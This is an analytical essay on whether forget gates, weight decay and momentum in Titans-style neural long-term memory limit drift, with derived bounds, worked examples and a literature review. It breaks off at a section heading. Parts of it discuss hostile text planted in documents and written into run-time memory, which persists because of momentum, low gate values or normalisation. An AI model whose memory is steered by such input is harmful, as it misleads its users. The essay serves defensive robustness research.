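# Forgetting gates and weight decay in neural long-term memory: do they limit accumulated drift?

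## What a neural long-term memory is and why forgetting might limit drift

A neural long-term memory is a part of a sequence model whose weights keep changing while the model runs. Sequence models process text, or other ordered data, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of them, including the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, keep their weights fixed after training. The Transformer uses earlier text through attention, which compares each token with the earlier tokens in a limited window and requires computation that grows with the square of the window's length. A neural long-term memory is one way to avoid that growth. The model compresses old tokens into the weights of a small network, the memory module (written M), and retrieves information from it later.

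*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) builds its neural long-term memory from a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of neural-network layers. The memory has a rule for writing and a rule for forgetting, and most versions of the model pair it with attention over a short window.

Developers test a model in its trained state, but a neural long-term memory keeps changing its weights at run time. After a hundred thousand tokens of a user's documents, the memory is no longer in the state that developers tested. Drift is the accumulated difference, either in the weights or in the behaviour they cause. Some drift is necessary, because the module stores information only by changing its weights. The concern is drift caused by off-distribution input, which is input unlike the training data, such as a corrupted file or text written to manipulate the model. Titans also shrinks the contents of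 its memory as it processes input, so the effect of such input might fade on its own.

### Storing text in weights

From each token x_t the model computes two vectors, a key k_t and a value v_t, by multiplying the token's representation by two matrices, W_K and W_V. The key acts as an address and the value as the content filed there. The memory should return the value when given the key, and the measure of its failure is the squared error

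ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t) = ‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

To read from the memory, the model computes a third vector, the query, and runs M on it without changing any weights. A query that resembles an old key returns something like the value stored with that key. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026), which applies the design to reinforcement learning, points out that recall depends on this resemblance, so the model has to learn projections that make later queries match earlier keys.

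The model learns in two loops. The inner loop runs whenever the model runs, taking gradient steps on the squared error that change only the weights of M. The outer loop is ordinary training, which sets everything else, including W_K, W_V, the memory's starting state M_0, and the small layers that compute the gates described below. The outer loop's weights stay fixed after training. Waide and Lieck use the older terms "fast weights" for the inner loop and "slow weights" for the outer. They also reset the memory to M_0 at the start of every episode, which stops drift from building up across episodes. This reset is a deployment choice that the update rule doesn't require.

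### The update rule, one term at a time

The simplest version of the rule is a single gradient step per token:

M_t = M_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in weight space in which the error grows fastest, and how fast it grows. The update steps in the opposite direction, and the size of the step depends on the write strength θ_t, which the model computes from the token. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient the *surprise*. If the memory already returns roughly the right value, the gradient is close to zero and the token barely changes the memory.

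*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), Google's plain-language account of the design, illustrates this with two inputs. The word "cat" produces a small gradient when the memory already predicts an animal. A picture of a banana peel in a financial report produces a very large gradient, and therefore a large write to the memory.

Surprise here measures how badly the memory maps one key to one value. It need not match how strange a human reader would find the text, or even how improbable the next word was. The Titans paper describes surprise as a gradient with respect to the input, but the update rule uses the gradient with respect to the memory's weights. With a squared error and a linear memory, this gradient is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ, so doubling the error Mk − v doubles the write.

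The second term is momentum:

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t
S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

Here η_t is the fraction of the previous update that carries over into the next one. Behrouz and colleagues added it because the gradient can become tiny after a few surprising steps, and the memory would then miss what follows a surprising moment. They compare this to human memory, where one startling event can make a person remember the whole period around it. The fraction depends on the token, so the model can drop the previous update when the context changes (η_t near 0) or keep nearly all of it when the token is closely related to those before it (η_t near 1).

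Read literally, the term carries forward only the earlier update and none of the later tokens' content. The rule implies that, with a constant η and no forgetting, one gradient is eventually written 1/(1 − η) times over, which is twice at η = 0.5 and ten times at η = 0.9.

The forget gate α_t completes the rule:

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t
S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

At each step the gate removes a fraction α_t of the memory, between 0 and 1, which the model also computes from the token. A value near 0 leaves the old contents nearly unchanged, and a value near 1 erases most of them. Even at α_t = 1 the erasure is not quite complete, because the rule gives M_t = S_t, and S_t still contains momentum from earlier tokens unless η_t is also zero.

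This operation is called weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step. It amounts to adding to the error a penalty on the squared size of the weights, as *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025) shows for a range of linear memories. In Titans, however, the rate of decay changes with every token.

Titans processes tokens in chunks for speed. It computes every gradient in a chunk against the memory as it stood when the chunk began, so the hardware can compute them in parallel. This implies, though the paper does not discuss it, that the gradients don't account for repetition within a chunk. If the same unusual token representation occurs ten times in a chunk, its surprise is as high the tenth time as the first.

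### One token, worked through

Suppose the memory is a single weight M and every key equals 1, so the memory's output is just M. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. M starts at 0.5, the leftover update S is 0.1, and the gates are θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A token then arrives with a value of 2.

- The memory returns 0.5, so the gradient is 2 × (0.5 − 2) = −3.
- The new update is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35.
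- The gate keeps nine tenths of the old weight: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.
- The new memory is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80.

If the token's value had been an ordinary 0.6, the gradient would have been −0.2, one fifteenth as large, and the memory would have ended at 0.52. Both versions of the memory then receive the same three tokens, each with value 0.6.

| After | M, odd first token | M, ordinary first token | Gap |
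|---|---|---|---|
| first token | 0.800 | 0.520 | 0.280 |
| second token | 0.855 | 0.519 | 0.336 |
| third token | 0.786 | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| fourth token | 0.678 | 0.497 | 0.181 |

The gap grows before it shrinks because momentum keeps applying the odd token's update after the token has passed. The forget gate causes only part of the later fall. All these tokens share one key, so each ordinary token also partly overwrites what the odd one wrote. This overwriting would not happen in a larger linear memory with the same gates if the later keys were at right angles to the odd token's key. The gap would then be about 0.42 after the fourth token, 1.5 times its initial size, and the gate would only just be starting to reduce it.

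### What the gate contributed in the original experiments

In an ablation study, Behrouz and colleagues used the memory module without attention and changed one component at a time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The long-context column gives accuracy on BABILong, a benchmark that tests reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents.

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Long-context accuracy (%) |
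|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory module | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
| No forget gate | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| Linear memory instead of a deep one | 28.49 | 46.97 | 85.34 |

Without weight decay, long-context accuracy fell by about seven points, from 92.68 to 85.60, and perplexity rose from 27.01 to 29.04. Behrouz and colleagues rank weight decay as the most valuable component. That holds for perplexity and reasoning, but switching to a linear memory lowered long-context accuracy very slightly more. The results date from the end of 2024 and the paper's largest model had 760 million parameters, so they are best read as history. They are good evidence that a fixed-size memory works better when it can discard things. However, perplexity, reasoning and long-context accuracy don't measure whether a bad input loses its influence, and a memory could do well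 on all three while still retaining a bad input.

Outside confirmation is partial. For *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) had to rebuild the system without official code, from a description they found ambiguous in several places. In their version, the memory module improved results on a film-recommendation task, raising the mean reciprocal rank (a score for how high the right item comes in the model's list) from 0.34 to 0.43. Their ablations removed the whole memory and never the forget gate alone, so they do not test the 85.60 figure.

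Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the rest of the network and let only the memory update on new text. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes they slowly got worse. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the frozen projections and the changing memory. Run-time writes could still matter, because the experiment measured their effect on accuracy over a whole test set, and a write that doesn't help on average can still change the answer to a particular query.

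### Where forget gates came from

The forget gate is much older than Titans. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network from 1997, carried an internal state from step to step with no way to empty it. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) found that on a continuous stream of input this state could grow without limit until the network broke down, so they added a gate through which a cell could learn to reset itself. Of all the motives in this history, theirs is the closest to a stability guarantee, but it concerned runaway growth on ordinary data.

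A second origin of neural long-term memory is work on fast weights, which are connections that change quickly. Irie and Gershman trace the idea to von der Malsburg in 1981 and to Hinton and Plaut in 1987, and credit Schmidhuber with first training one network to program the weights of another, in the early 1990s. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) used fast weights as temporary storage. Its rule, as given in *Memory and attention in deep learning* (2021), multiplies the old weights by a decay rate at every step before adding the new pattern, so the recent past counts for more. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) then showed that a variant of attention that needs less computation is a fast-weight memory with limited capacity. It proposed editing this memory with something close to the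 delta rule, a learning rule from 1960 that subtracts the value currently stored under a key before writing the new one. For a linear memory, the delta rule is a plain gradient step on squared error, which is also the starting point of the Titans rule.

By 2024 both remedies existed, but in separate models. Mamba-2 shrinks its whole memory by an input-dependent factor at each step but never subtracts an old value. DeltaNet subtracts old values but has no general decay. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) combined the two in Gated DeltaNet and described the decay as adaptive weight decay. (Their α is the fraction of the memory kept, whereas in Titans it is the fraction forgotten.) Titans adds momentum and a deep memory to that combination. Behrouz and colleagues state that without momentum the linear form of their rule is equivalent to Gated DeltaNet. This is very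 nearly right, but Gated DeltaNet measures its error against the memory after decay, while Titans uses the memory before decay, a variant that Irie and Gershman list separately.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, later reinterpreted the whole family of forget gates as penalties that balance new learning against retention. Work since then has made the gates more fine-grained. Kimi Delta Attention gives each channel of the memory its own decay rate, and Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, separate the gate that erases from the gate that writes. They aim to improve retrieval from a crowded memory of fixed size.

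This later work uses forgetting to deal with crowding. A linear memory can hold only as many fully separate key–value pairs as its dimension allows, and Yang and colleagues call what happens past that point "memory collisions". They tested the effect of decay on retrieval by having models find one planted fact in a long text. Decay hurt retrieval when the surrounding text was repetitive filler. At 8,000 tokens, Mamba-2 found the fact 30.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% for DeltaNet, which has no decay. When the surrounding text was real essays full of competing material, the models with decay did better. At 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet found the fact 18.6% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Behrouz and colleagues likewise describe the gate in Titans as a way to manage limited capacity over very long sequences by dropping information that the model no longer needs. They don't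 list safety as a purpose, so if the gate also limits the damage from hostile text, that is a side effect and needs separate evidence.

### Two opposed expectations

Forgetting might limit drift because the gate multiplies everything in the memory by 1 − α_t at every step, including anything written by odd or hostile inputs. When Behrouz and colleagues expand the update rule without momentum, each past gradient is weighted by the product of all the fractions kept since. If the gate stays at 0.01, and we ignore the effect of an old write on later gradients, then 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of a write, or about 0.7%, remains after 500 more tokens. By this argument, no single input can matter for long, but guaranteeing this would require further assumptions about the gates and the gradients.

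The worry concerns the part of the rule that writes to memory. Surprise sets the size of each write, and manipulative text can be surprising. An instruction buried in a financial report, for example, breaks the pattern much as the banana peel does. The Google account says that highly surprising input must be "prioritized for permanent storage", which fits poorly with a mechanism that decays everything. It also acknowledges that reliance on squared error can make models sensitive to outliers, and offers gentler error measures. But hostile text isn't always surprising, since an attacker can imitate the style of the surrounding document, and plenty of surprising text is harmless, such as a table of figures in the middle of a novel. Experiments would need to measure whether hostile text produces larger writes.

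The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, as long as the gate stays constant. In the worked example, the odd token's write was fifteen times the ordinary size. Under the same simplifications, with α at 0.01, it shrinks to the size of a fresh ordinary write in only about 270 tokens, because the decay is exponential. Lowering α prolongs a write far more than increasing its size does. At α = 0.0001, 95% of any write remains after 500 tokens.

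How well forgetting limits drift therefore depends a good deal on what the gate does after unusual input, and that response is learned. Behrouz and colleagues trained their language models on educational web text in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, so training favors gate settings that help predict that kind of text over that length. It doesn't specifically favor settings that open the gate after a hostile passage or keep it open a million tokens later. Because the model computes α_t from the input, whoever supplies the input also has some influence over how fast the memory forgets. Behrouz and colleagues allow α_t to be zero, which means no forgetting at that step.

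## Deriving a bound from the update rule

The amount of fading we can prove from the Titans rule depends on what we assume about the gates, the gradients and the rest of the model. The simplest approach is to start with strong assumptions and drop them one at a time. Formulas and worked numbers with no named source are derived from the Titans rule with invented gate settings, not measured from a trained memory.

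### Without momentum

Set the momentum η to zero and write g_t for the gradient at step t. The rule is then M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} − θ_t g_t. Substituting the same rule for M_{t−1}, then for M_{t−2}, and so on back to the start gives

M_t = β_t M_0 − Σ_{i=1}^{t} (β_t/β_i) θ_i g_i, where β_t = (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) ⋯ (1 − α_t)

Behrouz and colleagues use this unrolled sum to compute a whole chunk of updates in parallel. At step t, the write from step i has weight β_t/β_i, the product of the fractions kept at each step after i. The rule also multiplies the trained starting state M_0 by β_t, so it pulls the memory towards zero weights rather than back towards the state that developers tested.

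The product goes to zero only if the α values add up to infinity or the gate erases everything at some step. Because 1 − α is never more than e^(−α), the weight after n steps is at most e raised to minus the sum of the α values. The values 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, so half of the write remains forever even though the gate removes something at every step. With the values 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the write vanishes, but it takes 99 steps to fall to 1% and 999 steps to fall to 0.1%.

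Decay has a guaranteed minimum rate only if the forgetting gate has a floor, α_min, that it stays at or above for every input. After n steps, the weight on an earlier contribution is then at most (1 − α_min)^n. This bound halves about every 0.69/α_min tokens, which is 69 tokens for a floor of 0.01 and about 6,900 for a floor of 0.0001.

A gate that uses a sigmoid, a function whose output lies strictly between 0 and 1, never reaches zero but has no fixed floor above it. Lim and Yoon (2026) explain why in *Naju*, a sequence model with separate gates for keeping and writing. The logit, which is the number fed into the sigmoid, can be finite at every step and still grow in magnitude without limit over the sequence. They therefore assume a fixed limit on it. Even then, the floor can be too low to matter. A forget-gate logit of −10 gives α ≈ 0.000045 and a half-life of about 15,000 tokens, and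 a logit of −20 gives a half-life of over 300 million. Rounding can also remove the floor. If a program stores the kept fraction in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, any α below about 0.002 rounds to no forgetting.

A floor on α also makes the memory lose useful content. To keep half of a fact for 100,000 tokens without rewriting it, a memory needs an average α of at most about 0.000007 over that stretch. A floor of 0.01 makes this impossible for wanted and unwanted content alike.

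### With momentum

Now restore momentum, keep the gates constant, and treat the gradients as given numbers that don't respond to the state of the memory. A write of size 1 adds 1 to the memory, then η, then η² and so on, and the forget gate shrinks each addition from then on. After k steps the total weight of the write is

w_k = Σ_{j=0}^{k} (1 − α)^{k−j} η^j = [(1 − α)^(k+1) − η^(k+1)] / [(1 − α) − η]

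If 1 − α and η are equal, the formula becomes (k + 1)η^k.

With α = 0.01, η = 0.9 and k = 100, the numerator is 0.3624 − 0.00002 and the denominator is 0.09, so the weight is about 4.0. Without momentum it would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

| Steps after the write | Weight without momentum | Weight with η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 6.46 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 7.84 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.03 |
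| 239 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.072 |

The write grows for 24 steps, to almost eight times its initial size, and returns to its initial size 239 steps after it was made. Late in its decay, its weight is eleven times what it would be without momentum, but it falls by 1% per step in both cases.

The larger of 1 − α and η determines how quickly a write fades. In the table, that is 1 − α, the forget gate's term. Suppose instead that the gate removes 10% per step but the momentum η is 0.999. The gate alone would leave about 0.003% of a write after 100 steps. With momentum included, the formula gives a weight of 9.1, which then falls by only 0.1% per step. A lower limit on α therefore ensures that writes fade quickly only if η also has an upper limit.

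Momentum also lets a write recover almost completely from a full erasure. Suppose α jumps to 1 on the token right after an unusual write and then returns to 0.01, with η at 0.9 throughout. S still holds 0.9 of the write, which builds up in memory to a peak of 7.1, compared with 7.8 without the erasure. A reset meant to remove recent input therefore has to clear the momentum too.

When the gates vary from token to token, the formula still gives an upper limit if α_min replaces α and a ceiling η_max replaces η. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a related limit for another memory with momentum and decay. As both kept fractions approach 1, the weight of one token's write is at most its step size times the length of the chunk. This agrees with the two-rate formula, which gives k + 1 when both fractions equal 1. But the paper's limit applies within one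 chunk, and k + 1 grows without limit as the sequence lengthens. The paper's design also makes forgetting proportional to the step size, so a token with a step size near zero causes almost no forgetting, whatever its decay rate.

### Bounded size and fading influence

Bounded size and fading influence are two different properties one might want to prove. The memory has bounded size if the norm of its weights (their length as a vector) never exceeds a fixed value. It has fading influence if two runs that differ in one early input become indistinguishable as they receive identical later inputs.

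Bounded size follows quickly if one assumes that no single write θ_t g_t has a norm above some number G. With a gate floor, a momentum ceiling and no leftover update at the start,

‖M_t‖ ≤ (1 − α_min)^t ‖M_0‖ + G / [α_min (1 − η_max)]

The size of this bound depends on the limits a developer chooses, but even a small bound doesn't show that old input has stopped having an effect. For example, suppose a recurrent unit's state always stays between −1 and +1. If the unit feeds that state back strongly enough, it settles near +1 or −1 depending on an early input, and ordinary later input doesn't move it.

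*State-space fading memory* (Bainier, Chaillet and colleagues, 2026) formally defines fading influence and motivates the definition with two identical memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on past current. If the currents through them differ up to some time and are the same afterwards, fading memory makes the two voltages converge. The definition includes a curve that falls to zero with age and caps how much a past difference can still count. The paper proves that this kind of fading follows from *incremental input-to-state stability*, a standard property in control theory, provided that all inputs stay within a common limit and the starting states lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set. This property means that the gap between two runs is at most a term for their different starts, which dies away, plus a term for the largest difference in their inputs. The theorem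 covers continuous-time systems, so for a memory that updates token by token, the paper provides a useful definition but not a proof.

Lim and Yoon come close to a full proof for their own design. Each coordinate of the Naju state follows x_n = f_n x_{n−1} + v_n, where f_n is the fraction kept and v_n is the new write. They assume a limit A on the logit of f_n and a limit V on the size of v_n. With ρ = σ(A), where σ is the sigmoid, their theorem gives

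|x_n| ≤ ρ^n |x_0| + V/(1 − ρ)

With further limits on the readout, the output is bounded too. The inequality itself only limits the size of x, but within one layer the influence of earlier input also fades, because f_n and v_n depend on the layer's input and not on x. Two runs with the same later input therefore use the same f_n and v_n, and the gap between their values of x shrinks by at least the factor ρ at each step. The bound can be loose, since a logit limit of 5 multiplies V by about 149 and a limit of 10 multiplies it by about 22,000.

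The argument doesn't transfer directly to Titans, because a Titans write depends on what the memory already holds. Dutta (2026), in *CARVE*, a model whose gates can read the stored state, has the same difficulty. The CARVE theorem bounds the norm of the state S by

‖S_t‖ ≤ ρ^t ‖S_0‖ + M/(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the most that erasing and decay together can leave at any step. It requires a minimum erase gate above zero, a largest decay factor below 1, a write gate of at most 1, and updates with a norm of at most M (a number here, not the memory). The update in CARVE is the prediction error (v − Sk) times the key. It contains S, so assuming a limit on the update already assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to establish. (The paper's numerical example also needs a correction. It states a decay factor of 0.05 but gets ρ = 0.9025, which is 0.95 × 0.95 and corresponds to a decay that removes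 0.05.)

The CARVE theorem doesn't compare two runs either. Because the gates depend on the stored state, an early difference between the runs can change how the model erases and writes later tokens, even when those tokens are identical.

The difference between boundedness and fading influence is clearest in an earlier paper, *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020). It studies the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate value between −1 and 1. If the old state is in that range, the new state is too, so the state remains bounded for any input without a gate floor. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini also prove that a state starting outside the range enters it in finite time. To prove that influence fades, they need a further condition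 on the sizes of the weight matrices, which they describe as possibly very conservative.

Titans doesn't have the GRU's automatic limit. Lim and Yoon show that when one gate controls both keeping and writing, as in a weighted average, a model that keeps at least 1 − ε of the old state can write with strength at most ε. Titans computes θ_t and α_t separately, as Naju does with its own gates, so a model can write strongly and forget nothing on the same token. Allowing this can help a model both keep and replace facts. On sequences of 2,048 tokens, four times the training length, Naju scored 0.99 on a task that rewards keeping old facts and 0.89 on one that rewards replacing them. No other model in the comparison did well on both.

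Failing a stability condition also doesn't show that influence lasts. Bonassi and colleagues trained two three-layer GRUs to model a simulated system of four water tanks, penalising only one for breaking their stability condition. The condition requires a certain quantity to be below zero, and in the unpenalised network it was above 3,000. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so that network may still forget.

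Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, tested forgetting directly in a different GRU, which corrected position estimates for a mobile robot and had no stability constraint. They started two copies in different states and fed them the same inputs. In 20 trials, the gap between the copies shrank quickly. They describe this as forgetting "under any input", but 20 trials can't establish that, especially for inputs designed to prevent forgetting.

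### When the gradients depend on the memory

Treating the gradients as given hides a feedback loop, because each write changes the memory that determines the next gradient. For a linear memory, the loop is simple enough to analyse completely. The gradient is 2(Mk − v)kᵀ, and collecting the terms that contain M gives

M_t = M_{t−1} [(1 − α_t) I − 2θ_t k_t k_tᵀ] + 2θ_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Behrouz and colleagues scale every key to length 1. The bracket therefore multiplies the memory's response to the current key by 1 − α_t − 2θ_t, and its response to anything at right angles to that key by 1 − α_t. As long as θ_t is at most 1 − α_t, neither factor is larger in size than 1 − α_t.

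The gap between two runs follows the same equation without the last term, since both runs add the same 2θ_t v_t k_tᵀ. If the gate never falls below α_min, the gap after n identical tokens is at most (1 − α_min)^n times its original size. If the values v_t are also bounded, so is the size of the memory, with no separate assumption about gradients. These guarantees cover a single linear memory that has no momentum, updates one token at a time, and takes its keys, values and gates from the input alone.

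Processing tokens in chunks weakens the bound. Suppose ten tokens in a chunk have the same key, θ is 0.15 and forgetting is negligible. Updating token by token would multiply the gap along that key by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 each time, leaving about 3% of it. Titans instead computes all ten gradients at the start of the chunk, which subtracts 0.3 ten times and gives a factor of 1 − 3 = −2, so the gap doubles and changes sign. To rule this out, a developer has to limit the total write strength along one key in each chunk, as well as the write strength of each token.

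Deep memories have a more basic problem. Here the gap between two nearby runs changes by approximately

D_t ≈ [(1 − α_t) I − θ_t ∇²ℓ] D_{t−1}

The bracket is the Jacobian of the one-step update without momentum, the matrix that describes how a small change before the step affects the result. ∇²ℓ is the curvature of the error, or how the gradient changes as the weights change. In a direction of positive curvature, moderate writes shrink the gap faster than forgetting alone. In a direction of curvature −λ, the factor is 1 − α + θλ, so the gap grows whenever θλ exceeds α. With α = 0.01 and θλ = 0.02, a gap that stays in such a direction grows by 1% per token and is 2.7 times its original size after 100 tokens, compared with 0.37 times when the gradients are treated as given.

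A linear memory has no directions of negative curvature because its squared error is convex in the weights. For a deep memory, the curvature has two parts. One comes from how the output responds to each weight and is never negative. The other is proportional to the error Mk − v, and any negative curvature must come from this part. A token that the memory already predicts perfectly therefore can't push two nearby runs apart, but a token with a large error may. This proof is most likely to fail on surprising input, which is the case the bound is meant to cover.

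Momentum lowers the threshold for expansion. With constant gates and curvature, the memory and its leftover update together expand once θλ exceeds α(1 − η). For α = 0.01 and η = 0.9, the threshold is 0.001, compared with 0.01 without momentum. In the example with θλ = 0.02, momentum makes the gap grow by 10% per token instead of 1%.

The order of the operations matters much less. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a deep memory that applies decay first, then takes the gradient at the decayed weights. With a single step size, the factor becomes (1 − α)(1 + θλ), and expansion starts when θλ exceeds α/(1 − α), which is 0.0101 for α = 0.01.

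Andrieu and colleagues prove that any two runs of a continuous-time recurrent system on the same input converge exponentially if the system is contracting everywhere it operates, meaning that nearby states always approach each other at some minimum rate. For a Titans memory without momentum, the comparable requirement is that α exceeds θλ by a fixed margin in every state the memory can reach. Contraction only at the end of training, or only on ordinary text, would not be enough.

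Expansion on a few tokens needn't be permanent, since later tokens may shrink the gap again. It can be permanent, though, even with a gate floor. Take a memory with one hidden unit and two weights, a and b, whose output is b × max(0, a × key). Both weights start at 0.5, every key is 1, θ is 0.1, α is always 0.01 and there is no momentum. Two runs differ only in their first token:

- In the ordinary run, every token has the value 1. The weights settle at about 0.97 and the output at 0.95.
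- In the odd run, the first token has the value −10. The error is 10.25, the gradient on each weight is also 10.25, and both weights jump to 0.495 − 1.025 = −0.53. Every later token has the value 1.

After the odd token, a is negative, so the unit outputs 0 for a key of 1 and its gradient is also 0. Later tokens therefore can't correct it. The forget gate shrinks both weights towards zero, but the output is still 0 a million tokens later, whereas the ordinary run returns 0.95. Both memories have bounded size, but the odd token still affects the output after its write has faded, because it stopped the memory from learning anything that came after.

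A real memory has many hidden units, usually with smoother activations, and its keys vary, so later input could often revive a unit like this. The example shows only that a gate floor does not guarantee that the influence of earlier input will fade in a deep memory. Experiments are needed to find out how often something similar happens.

The last hidden assumption is that both runs use the same keys, values and gates once their input is the same. This can be true in the first memory layer of a stacked model, after the token that differs has left any attention window. But the next layer reads the first layer's output, which includes whatever the first memory returned. Its keys, values and gates therefore differ between the runs for as long as the first layer's memory differs, and each difference disturbs the upper memory again. Bonassi and colleagues prove that a stack of GRU layers has fading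 influence if every layer meets their condition. They had to prove this for GRUs specifically because they knew of no general result for stacks that update in discrete steps. A proof for one Titans layer would need a similar extension to cover a stack.

The "memory as a context" version of Titans has a feedback loop instead of this one-way structure. The model retrieves from the memory, passes the result through attention together with the current text, and writes the output of attention back into the memory, so what the memory stores next depends on what it returned last. Bainier and colleagues note that feedback preserves incremental stability if the loop meets a small-gain condition, which roughly means that a disturbance gets weaker each time it goes around. Someone would have to check this condition for the trained model.

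### Normalised outputs

Even if we can prove that an old write shrinks to almost nothing in the weights, its effect on the output may not shrink with it. Behrouz and colleagues normalise before the final output projection, and in the version that combines memory and attention through a gate, they also normalise the memory's output. Dutta uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries, so multiplying every entry by the same positive number doesn't change the result. If the forget gate halves the weights of a linear memory, it halves the memory's output for every query, and normalisation restores the original size.

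What counts in this case is the write's share of the memory's answer to a query. Suppose an odd write contributes B to that answer, other old content contributes A, and writes since then contribute N. In the simple case where these point the same way, the share of the odd write after n steps with constant α and no momentum is

B(1 − α)^n / [B(1 − α)^n + A(1 − α)^n + N]

If N is zero, the powers cancel and the share never changes, however much the memory has shrunk, so only new writing can displace the old write. Forgetting helps by shrinking the old content relative to the new. It may also cause some new writing, because a faded memory predicts ordinary text less well and produces larger gradients, but this writing refreshes only the keys that later text uses.

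The extreme case is a query that matches the odd write's key and nothing else in the memory. Suppose the output for that query first has entries of typical size 1, and α is 0.01 with no momentum. After 500 tokens the typical size is 0.0066. RMSNorm adds a small constant to avoid division by zero, and with a constant of 10⁻⁶ (a common choice) the normalised output is still 99% of full size. After 1,000 tokens it is about 4%, because the constant now dominates the divisor. In practice other keys would overlap with this one and interfere much earlier. Still, someone who knows which query to use could recover an old write at more than its decayed weight.

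The effect of decay depends on the state the memory decays toward. In Titans, the trained state M_0 shrinks along with everything else, so decay alone never makes an odd write smaller relative to M_0. *ParaTTT* keeps the trained weights fixed and decays only the changes made since training. For any query to which the trained weights give a substantial answer, an odd write's share of the output then shrinks even if nothing new arrives.

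For deep memories, the cancellation is exact only in special cases, such as layers with ReLU activations (the max(0, ·) function in the example above) and no bias terms. With other activations or with biases, shrinking the weights changes the function's shape as well as its scale, which could make a particular write larger or smaller.

### Assumptions to check

A developer who wants to claim fading influence for a particular model would have to show that each of the following holds for all permitted inputs, not only typical ones.

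| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Status in the published Titans design |
|---|---|---|
| The forget gate has a floor above zero, also after rounding | Without it there is no known rate of fading | Not ensured: α may be 0 |
| Momentum has a ceiling below 1 | Otherwise leftover updates can outlast the gate | Not ensured: η may approach 1 |
| Keys, values and write strengths have limits | Needed for bounded size | Keys have length 1; the update rule sets no limit on values or θ |
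| Total write strength per chunk is small enough along any one key | Prevents overshooting on repeated input | The update rule sets no such limit |
| α exceeds θλ, or α(1 − η) exceeds it with momentum, wherever the memory can go | Stops nearby runs from separating | No negative curvature in a linear memory; open for a deep one |
| Keys, values and gates don't depend on the memory, or the whole stack provably converges | Otherwise identical text can produce different updates | Fails in stacked layers and in the "memory as a context" version |
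| Shrinking the memory shrinks its effect on the output | Connects the weights to behaviour | Normalisation can break this |

With momentum and changing inputs, the condition in the fifth row is only a check on individual steps. Updates that are each stable under constant conditions can combine into an unstable sequence, so proving stability requires a single measure of the gap, covering both M and S, that shrinks on every permitted step.

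## Checking how much trained memories actually forget

The Titans rule lets the forget gate go to zero and momentum approach 1, but a trained model might never use those settings. To find out, researchers have to log the gates of a trained model or measure how long early input keeps changing its output.

### What training teaches the gates

Ordinary training encourages forgetting only when it lowers the prediction error on the training sequences. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) studied how gates learn under such training, using small recurrent networks and sequences in which only two tokens mattered. The network had to identify which of two pairs of symbols the tokens came from and decide whether they matched. When the two tokens were always at opposite ends, GRUs and LSTMs fell to about 50% accuracy on long sequences, which is the score for recognising the pair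 and guessing whether the tokens matched. Fan and colleagues then moved both tokens into the last ten positions in 20% of the training sequences, and accuracy on the long gaps rose to roughly 90% or more.

The explanation lies in the training signal. For recurrent units whose gates depend only on the current token, Fan and colleagues show that an error at step T reaches the gate at step t multiplied by

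(1 − α_{t+1})(1 − α_{t+2}) ⋯ (1 − α_T)

In a memory without momentum, this product is also the weight of a write from step t. So a gate that erases a write before the model needs it also erases most of the training signal that would have taught the gate to keep it. The gate can first learn to keep writes over short gaps between writing and use, and the same gate then works over long gaps.

In the successful runs that Fan and colleagues inspected, the networks kept their state across uninformative tokens and updated it on informative ones. Such a gate would preserve an unwanted write across those uninformative tokens equally well. These networks had fewer than 2,000 parameters, so they illustrate a mechanism but are not evidence of typical gate values in a language model.

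Training can also shorten memory. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with units that track whether a pattern has occurred. Each unit started by keeping about 99% of its value per token, a half-life of 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life was about 1.5 tokens, and none of the 1,536 units of the main type kept more than 96.3% per token. These units learned to detect local grammatical patterns, for which a long memory helps little.

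### A task that requires recall after a delay

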